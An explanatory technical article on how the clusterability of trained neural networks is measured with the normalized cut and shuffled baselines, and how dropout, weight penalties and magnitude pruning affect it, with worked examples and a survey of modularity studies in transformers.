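# How dropout, weight decay and pruning affect the clusterability of trained neural networks

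## What is a clusterable network, and how is clusterability measured?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer's neurons by the weights of its connections to them, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights. At each step, an optimization algorithm measures the network's error, or loss, on a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the size of the shift is the gradient times a learning rate.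 Adam, a popular alternative, also divides each weight's shift by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients.

A network is clusterable when its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The ordinary training loss contains no term that rewards this. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured how clusterable image classifiers become anyway, and how this changes with training choices that engineers make for other reasons. Most of the numbers on the subject come from that paper and depend on its definitions.

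One reason to care about clusterability is that it could make it easier to remove a single ability or body of knowledge from a trained network while leaving the rest intact. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an idealized modular network in which the overall task needs every sub-task, and each sub-task has its own single group of neurons that does nothing else. Silencing one group in such a network would delete one ability and leave the others unchanged. Real networks need not look like this, and clusterability concerns only the strength of connections, so a tightly connected group may not perform any task that a person would recognize. Still, weak connections between groups would at least limit how much the rest of the network depends on the group being removed. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020),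 an earlier version of this line of work, lists removing unwanted behavior among the possible uses of clustering, but cautions that its methods reveal almost nothing about what any given module does.

### The training choices

Dropout sets randomly chosen neuron activations to zero at each training step. If hᵢ is the output of neuron i, training replaces it with

mᵢhᵢ, where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise,

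and draws a fresh mᵢ every time. When Hinton and Srivastava (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced the method, they omitted half of the hidden neurons on each training case. The purpose is to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit accidents of its training data. A neuron that cannot count on any particular partner being present has to be useful in many contexts. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the procedure as sampling from an exponentially large family of thinned networks. After training, the whole network runs with nothing dropped and with its weights scaled down (by the factor 1 − p), which approximates an average over the family.

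An L2 penalty adds to the loss f a cost proportional to the sum of squared weights:

f(θ) + (λ′/2) Σ θᵢ²

Here θ stands for all the weights and λ′ sets the strength. The extra term contributes λ′θᵢ to the gradient of each weight, so it pulls large weights toward zero harder than small ones. Weight decay does something similar without touching the loss. At each step it shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion λ, then applies the usual update with learning rate α:

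θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

Under plain SGD, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty. The penalized update is θ − α(∇f + λ′θ), which rearranges to (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇f, so weight decay with λ = αλ′ takes the same steps. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes the usual purpose of weight decay as controlling the growth of weights and preventing overfitting.

An L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects under Adam. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) explains that Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by the typical size of each weight's gradients. Weights with large gradients therefore shrink less than they would under weight decay, and no penalty strength λ′ makes the two methods equivalent. The paper's alternative, AdamW, shrinks every weight at the same rate, separately from the gradient update. AdamW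 is now standard for large language models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical weight decay setting (the shrinkage per step is this setting times the learning rate). Software libraries often label the L2 penalty "weight decay", which makes the two easy to confuse. Filan and colleagues trained with Adam and an L2 penalty of strength 5 × 10⁻⁵, so applying their results to weight decay in modern language models requires assuming that the two methods affect clusterability similarly.

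An L1 penalty charges for absolute values instead of squares:

f(θ) + λ₁ Σ |θᵢ|

An L1 penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force, whatever the weight's size, and drives many weights to zero or very near it. An L2 penalty pushes a weight of 0.01 with a hundredth of the force it applies to a weight of 1, so it tends to leave many small weights in place. Engineers use L1 penalties to reduce overfitting and to make networks sparse. A network's sparsity is the fraction of its weights that are zero.

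Magnitude pruning imposes sparsity directly. In the version that Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, proposed, the software sorts the weights of each layer by absolute value and masks the smallest to zero until the layer reaches a target sparsity. Training continues with the mask in place, masked weights receive no updates, and the target rises over time. With a starting sparsity s₀, a final sparsity s₁, and a fraction u of the pruning period gone, the target is

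s(u) = s₁ + (s₀ − s₁)(1 − u)³

The cubic term makes pruning fast at first, when many connections are redundant, and slow toward the end. Filan and colleagues used this schedule to go from 50% to 90% sparsity, so the network reached 85% halfway through. People usually prune a network to make it smaller. When Zhu and Gupta removed half the weights of InceptionV3, an image classifier, its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 78.0%. With 87.5% of the weights removed, its accuracy was 74.6%.

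### From a network to a graph

Clusterability is a property of graphs, so the network must first be converted to one. For a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, each neuron becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge, whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph excludes neurons that have lost all their connections to pruning.

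For a convolutional neural network (CNN), Filan and colleagues make each hidden channel a node. A channel applies one learned filter at every position across an image. Each channel in one convolutional layer connects to each channel in the next through a small two-dimensional grid of weights, a slice of the filter. The strength of the edge is the sum of the absolute values in that slice. They also tried the root of the sum of squares and found much the same results. They leave the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end out of the graph. Many CNNs also use batch normalization between layers, which divides each channel's signal by its running standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor γ, so they scale the edges in the same way.

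The weight-based graph leaves out much of the information in a network. It uses the absolute values of the weights, so it doesn't distinguish connections that excite from those that suppress, and it omits biases. It also ignores the data, so a large weight from a neuron that almost never fires counts as much as the same weight from a neuron that fires constantly. This means that anyone with the weights can measure clusterability without having the training data or running the network. Hod and colleagues also tested a graph whose edge strengths are the squared rank correlations between pairs of neurons' activations over a set of inputs. This graph reflects what the neurons do on real data, and it also connects neurons in distant layers. Filan and colleagues used the weight-based graph for all their comparisons of dropout, penalties and pruning.

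### The n-cut

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j. The degree of neuron i is the total strength of its edges, dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. The volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of the degrees of its members. W(X, Y) is the total strength of the edges between groups X and Y.

An obvious way to split a graph into k groups is to minimize the total strength of the edges between them. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains why this tends to fail: the cheapest cut often just snips one weakly connected node off the rest. The normalized cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by dividing what leaves each cluster by the cluster's volume:

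n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest of the network) / vol(Xᵢ)

A cluster with only one node contributes the maximum, 1, because all of its edge weight goes to nodes outside the cluster. A low n-cut requires clusters that have a large total edge weight, most of it on edges within the cluster. Some texts put a factor of ½ in front of the sum, which halves every value, but Filan and colleagues do not. Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same constant does not change the n-cut, because the constant cancels, so a method that only shrank every weight in the same proportion would have no effect on it.

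Raw n-cuts are hard to interpret, but dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, k, gives the crossing share, the average fraction of a cluster's connection weight that leaves it. A thought experiment in the appendix to Filan and colleagues expresses this quotient as a probability. We cut every edge in the middle, leaving a stub with the strength of the whole edge on each of its two end neurons. We then pick one of the k clusters uniformly at random, and one of the stubs attached to that cluster with probability proportional to strength. The chance that the stub belongs to an edge leading out of the cluster is exactly the n-cut divided by k.

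For scale, if all of a network's connections have the same strength and the neurons of every layer are split evenly into k clusters, only one in k of a neuron's neighbors is in its own cluster, so the crossing share is (k − 1)/k. With 12 clusters, the number that Filan and colleagues normally use, the crossing share is 0.92 and the n-cut is 11. With the 4 clusters of the 2020 paper, the crossing share is 0.75 and the n-cut is 3. Neither measure can be compared directly between studies that use different numbers of clusters, though the number makes little difference to the qualitative results unless it is very small.

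For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, which form two parallel pathways. One runs from input 1 through hidden neuron 1 to output 1, and the other from input 2 through hidden neuron 2 to output 2. Connections within a pathway have weight 1, and connections between pathways have weight 0.1. If each pathway is a cluster, each input or output has degree 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and each hidden neuron has degree 2.2 because it has connections on both sides. Each pathway therefore has volume 1.1 + 2.2 + 1.1 = 4.4. Four connections of weight 0.1 run between the pathways, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.4/4.4 = 0.18. The crossing share is 0.09, which means that about a tenth of each pathway's connection weight leads out of it.

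### Finding the clusters

The right clusters are obvious in the tiny network, but finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so an exact answer is impractical for large graphs such as real networks. Spectral clustering is the standard approximation. Filan and colleagues use Shi and Malik's 2000 version, which works as follows.

1. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A is the table of edge strengths and D is the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Divide each row by the degree of its neuron to get the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L.
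2. Compute the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is an assignment of one number to each neuron that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor.
3. Give each neuron k coordinates, namely its values in the k eigenvectors.
4. Run k-means on these points. This is a simple algorithm that places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

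If a network consisted of k groups with no connections between them, its normalized Laplacian would have the eigenvalue zero exactly k times, with eigenvectors that are constant on each group. All the neurons in a group would then land on the same point, and k-means could easily find the groups. Weak connections between the groups spread the points out but don't merge the groups. In the tiny network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't help separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector assigns +1 to every neuron in one pathway and −1 to every neuron in the other, which lets k-means separate the two pathways easily.

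The eigenvalue of 0.18 is connected to the n-cut of 0.18 because spectral clustering solves a relaxed version of the n-cut problem. The original problem requires every neuron to belong wholly to one cluster, while the relaxed version also allows fractional assignments. Allowing more solutions cannot raise the minimum, so the sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut of any partition into k clusters. In the tiny network, this bound is 0 + 0.18 = 0.18. Splitting the network into its two pathways gives an n-cut of 0.18, so no other split into two clusters can have a lower one.

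For large networks, a published n-cut is the value of the clustering that the algorithm happened to find, and a better one may exist. Converting the algorithm's fractional answers into whole clusters can make the clustering worse, and von Luxburg stresses that there is no guaranteed limit on how much. She cites a family of ladder-shaped graphs on which a closely related method cuts through half the length of the ladder, when cutting two edges would have been enough. She says the method is popular because the linear algebra is easy, not because its solutions are especially good. The result also depends on where k-means places its initial centers. The software that Filan and colleagues used tries ten random starts by default, and they raised this to 100 for the largest image classifiers because the results were less stable there.

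### The same function with a different n-cut

A more serious difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function but have graphs with different edge weights. If a ReLU neuron receives ten times its usual input, it produces exactly ten times its usual output. So multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's function unchanged. The table shows this rescaling for hidden neuron 1 of the tiny network.

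| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 (within) | 1 | 10 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 (across) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 (across) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 (within) | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 (within) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hidden 1 to output 2 (across) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hidden 2 to output 1 (across) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 (within) | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight across | 0.4 | 1.21 |
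| Volume of pathway 1 | 4.4 | 21.41 |
| Volume of pathway 2 | 4.4 | 5.21 |
| N-cut of the two pathways | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but the n-cut of the same partition rises from 0.18 to 1.21/21.41 + 1.21/5.21 = 0.29. The preferred partition also changes. Moving output 1 into the wrong pathway now gives an n-cut of 0.28, slightly lower than that of the true division, because the connection from hidden neuron 1 to output 1 has become so weak.

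This matters for comparing training methods, because they treat such rescalings differently. The squared weights around hidden neuron 1 add up to 2.02 in the original network and about 101 in the rescaled one, so an L2 penalty pushes the second network back toward the first. In general, the penalty favors neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are in balance. Training without a penalty does not do this, so two training methods could produce networks with different n-cuts even if the computations inside were equally separable. Rescaling also affects magnitude pruning, because it changes which weights are smallest. Removing half the weights in each layer of the original network removes exactly the four connections between the pathways and leaves a perfect split. In the rescaled network, the connection from hidden neuron 1 to output 1 has the same magnitude as a connection between the pathways,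 so pruning could remove either one.

When Filan and colleagues added a term to the loss that directly rewards clusterability, they reset the weights after every step so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights had the same overall size. This prevented training from lowering the n-cut by rescaling neurons without making the network more modular. They describe no such step for their comparisons of dropout, L1, L2 and pruning. Batch normalization partly protects CNNs, because multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10 and the two cancel in the graph, but training can still trade off γ against the outgoing weights. It is unknown how much of the measured difference between training methods comes from rescaling. Rescaling seems unlikely to explain all of it, but a modest gap in n-cut, such as one between an L2-trained MLP and an unpenalized one,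 is weaker evidence of a difference in modularity than it appears.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

A training method can also lower the n-cut by making weights uneven in size, without arranging neurons into groups. A layer with a few large weights and many tiny ones tends to have a lower n-cut than a layer with weights of equal size, even when the large weights are in random places, because the cut can separate neurons joined by tiny weights. Pruning and the L1 penalty both produce such layers.

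Filan and colleagues therefore keep two notions apart. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut alone, and a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Relative clusterability is a comparison with shuffled networks, copies of the trained network in which the weights of each layer have been randomly rearranged. A shuffled network has the same sparsity and the same collection of weights in each layer as the original, and differs only in which neurons they connect. For MLPs the authors shuffle each layer's weight matrix; for CNNs they build the graph first and then shuffle the edges between channels. They make 50 shuffled copies of each trained network, run spectral clustering on every copy, and check where the trained network's n-cut falls among the 50. (A stricter variant, relevant to pruning, shuffles only the non-zero weights and so keeps the pattern of connections.)

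The tiny network is a useful test case because all of its shuffles can be listed. Each layer has two weights of 1 and two of 0.1, which can be arranged in six ways, so the two layers together have 36 arrangements. Six of the 36 have a best split into two with an n-cut of 0.18, the lowest of any arrangement. Because the network is so small, a sixth of its shuffles match its n-cut, so it shows no convincing relative clusterability despite its neat appearance. Two of those six arrangements have no parallel pathways. In them, both inputs connect strongly to one hidden neuron and both outputs connect strongly to the other, so every signal must pass through a weak connection to get from input to output. A low n-cut can therefore come from sequential stages as easily as from parallel pathways, but removing a stage has very different effects from removing a pathway.

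Shuffling also doesn't solve the rescaling problem. When a single neuron has large incoming and small outgoing weights, the shuffled copies contain the same values, but spread across the whole layer. The n-cuts of the trained network and its copies both change, but not necessarily by the same amount. More generally, shuffling destroys every regularity in how the weights are arranged, including ones unrelated to clusters. For example, a network can differ from its shuffled copies because a few neurons have most of a layer's weight.

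Two statistics summarize the comparison. The Z-score is the trained network's n-cut minus the average n-cut of the shuffles, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffles. A negative Z-score means that the trained network is more clusterable than its typical shuffle. The p-value estimates how often a random arrangement of the same weights would do at least as well as the trained one. If r of the n shuffles have an n-cut as low as the trained network's or lower, the usual estimate is

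p = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

The ones are added because the trained network is itself one of the possible arrangements. Without them, a network that beat every shuffle would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genomics research often left out the added ones, which understated p-values by about one over the number of permutations.

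With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. A network gets this p-value if its n-cut is lower than that of every shuffle, however small or large the gap. The tables in Filan and colleagues report how many of the networks trained in a given way reached p < 0.02, usually out of five per condition. If training did nothing to arrange the weights, all five would be extremely unlikely to reach it. One out of five is weak evidence, because at least one network would reach it by chance about 9% of the time.

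The Z-score has no such limit, but it depends on how much the shuffles vary as well as on the size of the gap between them and the network. Filan and colleagues compared several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100 shuffles each. ResNet-18 had an n-cut of 7.90 against an average of 8.51 for its shuffles, but the shuffles varied so much that the Z-score is only about −2. ResNet-34 had 6.318 against 6.375. That gap is less than a tenth as large, but the shuffles were so nearly identical that the Z-score is around −57 (the published standard deviation, 0.001, is too rounded to give a precise figure). Both networks have a p-value of 0.01. The crossing share is lower than the shuffles' average by about 5 percentage points for ResNet-18 and half a point for ResNet-34.

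## Are trained networks more clusterable than random ones?

A trained network can be more clusterable than random ones in two senses. It can have a lower n-cut than untrained networks of the same design, or a lower n-cut than copies of itself with the weights shuffled. The first can be true without the second, because uneven weights alone can bring the n-cut below its level before training.

### Networks trained without regularization or pruning

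The simplest test uses networks trained with no dropout, no penalty and no pruning. Filan and colleagues trained three designs this way, with five runs for each combination of design and dataset. They trained an MLP with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a small CNN with three convolutional layers of 64 channels on either MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format). They trained the third design, a version of the much deeper CNN VGG-16, on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. They also measured 100 freshly initialized networks of each design.

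| Network and dataset | N-cut at initialization | N-cut after training | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs with p < 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 9.88 | 10.08 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 | 10.67 ± 0.02 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.64 | 10.67 ± 0.02 | 1 of 5 |
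| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 ± 0.24 | 0 of 5 |

Both claims hold for the MLPs. About half of the fall in n-cut, measured from the middle of the initial range, also appears in the shuffled networks, so it comes from weights becoming uneven. The other half comes from how the weights are arranged. The fall is consistent but small. On MNIST the crossing share drops from about 0.86 to 0.84, so more than four-fifths of a typical cluster's connection weight still leads out of it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes even its pruned MLPs as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

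The n-cuts of the trained small CNNs are below the range at initialization, but shuffling the trained weights gives almost the same values, so there is no sign that training arranged the channels into groups. The test may also miss some structure. The graph includes only three layers of channels and the two sets of connections between them, so the test would miss any groups that involve the fully connected layers.

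The VGG networks are far less clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues write that unpruned VGGs are not more clusterable than before training, although the average for their unregularized runs, 8.19, is slightly below the initial range. Training has made the weights so uneven that a random arrangement of them is very clusterable (3.82), but the arrangement that training produced is not.

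A layer in which a few channels have most of the weight could produce such a gap. Suppose that four channels connect to four channels in the next layer, through four strong edges of weight 1 and twelve weak edges of weight 0.01. If the strong edges join four separate pairs of channels, each pair makes a good cluster, and the n-cut for four clusters is 0.12. If all four strong edges lead to the same channel, any division into four clusters cuts most of them, and the lowest possible n-cut is 3.0, out of a maximum of 4. Shuffling scatters the strong edges, so a trained network whose strong edges meet at a few channels would have a much higher n-cut than its shuffles. This is only a plausible explanation for the VGGs, but it shows that a network with a higher n-cut than its shuffles may still have structure, in the form of hubs rather than clusters.

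### ImageNet classifiers

ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are two of the six public ImageNet classifiers that Filan and colleagues measured, all trained by other researchers.

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 0.01 |
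| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 0.02 |

Five of the six networks have a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles. For the sixth, Inception-V3, the p-value implies that one shuffle had an n-cut at least as low. This is the best evidence that relative clusterability occurs outside toy problems, though some of the gaps are tiny. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training alone, because there is only one network of each kind, the paper gives no n-cuts for untrained copies, and the training recipes were not designed to isolate the effect of regularization.

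Absolute n-cut values mostly reflect architecture. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular design, in which layers split into parallel branches. Shuffling weights within each layer doesn't change the wiring between layers, so the shuffled copies keep the branches and have almost the same n-cut. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues) describes image classifiers up to ImageNet scale as "often highly clusterable". That is true of Inception-V3, where only about a quarter of a typical cluster's connection weight leads out of it, but engineers built in most of that structure before training.

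However, architecture alone does not determine whether a trained network is more clusterable than its shuffles. The VGG-16 trained on ImageNet is more clusterable than its shuffles, but the VGG-16 variant trained on CIFAR-10 without regularization is far less clusterable than its shuffles. The two networks differ in their data and in how they were trained, so a claim that "VGG networks are clusterable" needs to specify both.

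### Does optimization alone produce clusters?

An MLP could become more clusterable because it learns something, or because thousands of gradient updates have that effect whatever the data. To distinguish these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained the same MLPs on images of pure noise. Every pixel had an independent random value and every image had a random label from 0 to 9, so the MLPs could only memorize individual images.

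In the first experiment, networks trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 60,000 such images, too many for them to memorize. The second extended training to 1,000 epochs, in case clusters take longer to form on noise. The third made memorization possible by cutting the dataset to 3,000 images, training for 100 epochs and presenting the images in the same order each time. Each experiment had ten runs with dropout and ten without. The networks were measured before and after pruning, but comparisons with shuffles were published only for the pruned networks.

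| Images and epochs before pruning | Dropout | Training accuracy | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after pruning | Average n-cut of shuffles | Runs with p < 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 for 20 | No | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 for 20 | Yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.31 | 9.32 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 for 1,000 | No | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 for 1,000 | Yes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.30 | 9.31 | 0 of 10 |
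| 3,000 for 100 | No | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 for 100 | Yes | 21% | 10.22 | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

Networks that stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, had n-cuts within the initial range until pruning. Pruning then lowered their n-cuts and those of their shuffles equally. The networks that memorized every label had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles in every run.

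The number of updates cannot explain this difference. With batches of 128 images, the memorizing networks received about 2,400 updates before pruning, compared with about 9,400 in the first experiment and almost 470,000 in the second. The distance the weights moved might matter, though. When labels are unlearnable, the updates from different batches largely cancel, so hundreds of thousands of them may leave a network close to where it started, whereas successful learning moves weights consistently in particular directions. Comparing how far the weights moved in each experiment would help show whether clusters come from solving the problem or from any large, consistent change to the weights.

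The dropout runs fit the idea that learning affects clusterability. Dropout made memorization much harder, and only six of the ten networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Filan and colleagues conclude that dropout fails to promote clusterability when it prevents memorization. It is hard to say how closely memorization and clusterability were related from run to run, because the 21% training accuracy is an average and probably understates what the networks had learned. On MNIST, the dropout networks were more accurate on test images than on training images, which suggests that the software calculated training accuracy while neurons were still dropping out.

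The evidence is weaker for unpruned networks. Before pruning, the memorizing networks without dropout had an average n-cut of 10.09, a little below the initial range. The 2020 paper ran the same experiment with four clusters instead of 12 and found an average of 2.46, slightly above the initial range of 2.3 to 2.45. In its 1,000-epoch experiment, one of the ten networks without dropout and three of the ten with it had lower n-cuts after pruning than all 320 of their shuffles, even though they had learned nothing measurable. The paper calls this result "somewhat ambiguous", and it did not recur in the later version with 12 clusters.

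The experiments make it unlikely that the optimizer produces clusters regardless of the data, but they don't show that the clusters correspond to meaningful parts of a problem. Random labels have no natural sub-tasks, yet after pruning, networks that had memorized them were 0.41 below their shuffles, compared with 0.30 for MLPs that had learned MNIST and 0.35 for Fashion-MNIST. If memorizing noise produces clusters at least as distinct as those from recognizing digits, clusters are poor evidence that a network has divided its task in a way a person would recognize.

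The task makes some difference. Filan and colleagues put two narrowed MNIST digits side by side in one image and trained MLPs to output the last digit of their sum, which should favor processing each half separately. All five unpruned networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, compared with two of five when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. On Fashion-MNIST the pattern was similar but weaker, and the task with two different images gave a higher n-cut than the task with matching ones, so the benefit was only relative to the shuffles. MLPs trained to calculate 512 polynomials that share a few terms had an n-cut of 9.81, against 10.19 for their shuffles. But pruned networks trained on a mixture of digits and vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on each kind of image alone. If separate regions of a network specialized in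 separate kinds of input, the mixture should have given the lowest n-cut.

### Transformers and language models

All the n-cuts above come from MLPs and CNNs, and nearly all from image classifiers. Language models use a different design, the transformer, which alternates between attention heads and small MLPs. The attention heads move information between words, and the MLPs process each word's information separately. The graph that Filan and colleagues use can't be applied directly to a transformer, because no single weight links a neuron in one MLP to a neuron in the next. All the components read from and add to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream. Studies of transformers since 2023 have used several other measures, which test different things from the n-cut.

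In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked whether neurons with the same function sit in the same group. One of their models was T5, an ordinary language model. They divided the neurons in each of its MLPs into 16 groups, called experts, putting neurons together if they tend to be active at the same time. They then scored each neuron on how well its activity predicted the answers to 576 small yes-or-no problems. The problems covered three functions: telling apart two senses of a word, checking whether a fact was true, and doing standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They counted an expert as functional if it had significantly more of the top 1% of neurons for one of these functions than expected by chance.

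| T5 version and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, groups of co-active neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

The percentages are the share of experts that counted as functional. Random groups in the trained network score well above zero because the same neurons tend to be good at many related problems, which breaks the assumption behind the significance test. Comparing the two trained rows is therefore more useful, and it shows that specialized neurons are concentrated in certain groups, especially for facts and language tasks. Zhang and colleagues grouped the untrained network's neurons only at random, so comparing it with the trained network shows that training creates specialized neurons, but not that it gathers them into groups.

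A network can have this kind of modularity and still have the worst possible n-cut. Each expert consists of neurons from a single layer, and the graph that Filan and colleagues use has no edges between neurons in the same layer. All of an expert's connection weight would therefore lead out of it, so its crossing share would be 1. Zhang and colleagues measured whether similar neurons have similar functions, whereas the n-cut measures how much of each group's connection weight leads to the rest of the network.

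*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compared trained and untrained versions of ViT, an image classifier, and Mistral 7B, a language model, clustering both versions in the same way. In each MLP, neurons with similar incoming weights were put into the same cluster. The study then selected the neurons that were unusually active on one category of image or text. These neurons were concentrated in fewer clusters in the trained networks than in the untrained ones. The match between clusters and categories was strongest in the early layers of ViT and in the early and late layers of Mistral. However, which categories shared neurons was partly predictable from the untrained networks, so some of the apparent specialization was present before training. The study used one random initialization per model, and the paper describes its interpretation as still somewhat qualitative.

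The measure closest in spirit to the n-cut comes from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, who used only the weights. For every pair of components in which one can pass information to the other, Wang calculated a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the first component writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix through which the second reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of squared entries. C is high when the first component writes in the directions that the second reads. If the directions were random, the average of C² would be 1/d, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 small). Like shuffling, this baseline keeps the strengths of each component's connections and randomizes only how they line up.

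In an untrained model, coupling between attention heads matched the baseline. In the trained models, which ranged from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 70–89% of head pairs were far from it. Many of those pairs were less strongly coupled than chance would predict, so coupling seems to be selectively weak between some heads as well as selectively strong between others. In Pythia, a family of language models with published training checkpoints, the strongest couplings appeared within the first thousand training steps. Zhang and colleagues also found early organization among experts, whose functions were largely stable after about 15% of training, whereas those of individual neurons became so only after about 75%.

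Strong couplings do not have to form clusters, since they could all run through a few central heads, like the hub in the four-channel example. Wang therefore also sorted the heads into communities. One community contained all five heads known to help a model copy text from earlier in its input, and disabling that community removed 94.7% of that ability. This is better evidence of a working module than a low n-cut would be, but it concerns only one well-studied ability.

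*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found no groups among neurons with an unusually large effect on the prediction of rare words in the last MLP of two language models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu linked neurons whose activity was correlated and calculated the modularity of the resulting graph, which is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Unlike with the n-cut, a higher score means clearer groups. The rare-word neurons scored 0.07 to 0.11 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen neurons, and the Pythia results similarly showed no clear difference. Because the random neurons came from the same trained models, the study shows that rare-word neurons are no more clustered than other neurons, but doesn't test whether training made the whole network more clusterable.

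Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked with much larger units. They pruned three Llama-family models to estimate which blocks of weights matter for which datasets, linked blocks that support similar skills, and searched for communities among them. Each community had its own mix of skills, but the skills did not group according to standard psychological categories such as memory or social cognition. The links represent shared skills rather than connections in the model, so two blocks can be in the same community without exchanging information.

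## How does pruning change clusterability?

Magnitude pruning should make groups of neurons more distinct if most of the weak connections run between groups. But sparsity alone lowers the n-cut, so only a comparison with shuffled networks can show whether pruning disproportionately removed connections between groups.

### MLPs

Filan and colleagues included pruning in their experiments because pressure to minimize connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biological systems. They trained each MLP for 20 epochs, until it had nearly converged, and measured its n-cut. They then trained it for 20 more epochs while raising its sparsity from 50% to 90% on the cubic schedule. The first pruning step removed half the weights, and further steps every 10 updates removed a few more each. They took the two sparsity levels from a software tutorial, so 90% has no special significance for clusterability.

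The table shows the results for MLPs trained without dropout or a penalty. The gap is the average n-cut of the shuffled networks minus the average n-cut of the trained networks, calculated before rounding.

| Task | N-cut before pruning | N-cut after | Shuffles before | Shuffles after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.02 | 8.88 | 10.17 | 9.18 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.88 | 8.69 | 10.08 | 9.03 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
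| Two matching digits | 10.04 | 8.92 | 10.10 | 9.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Sum of two digits | 9.87 | 8.46 | 10.31 | 9.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Two matching clothes | 9.78 | 8.45 | 9.92 | 8.80 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
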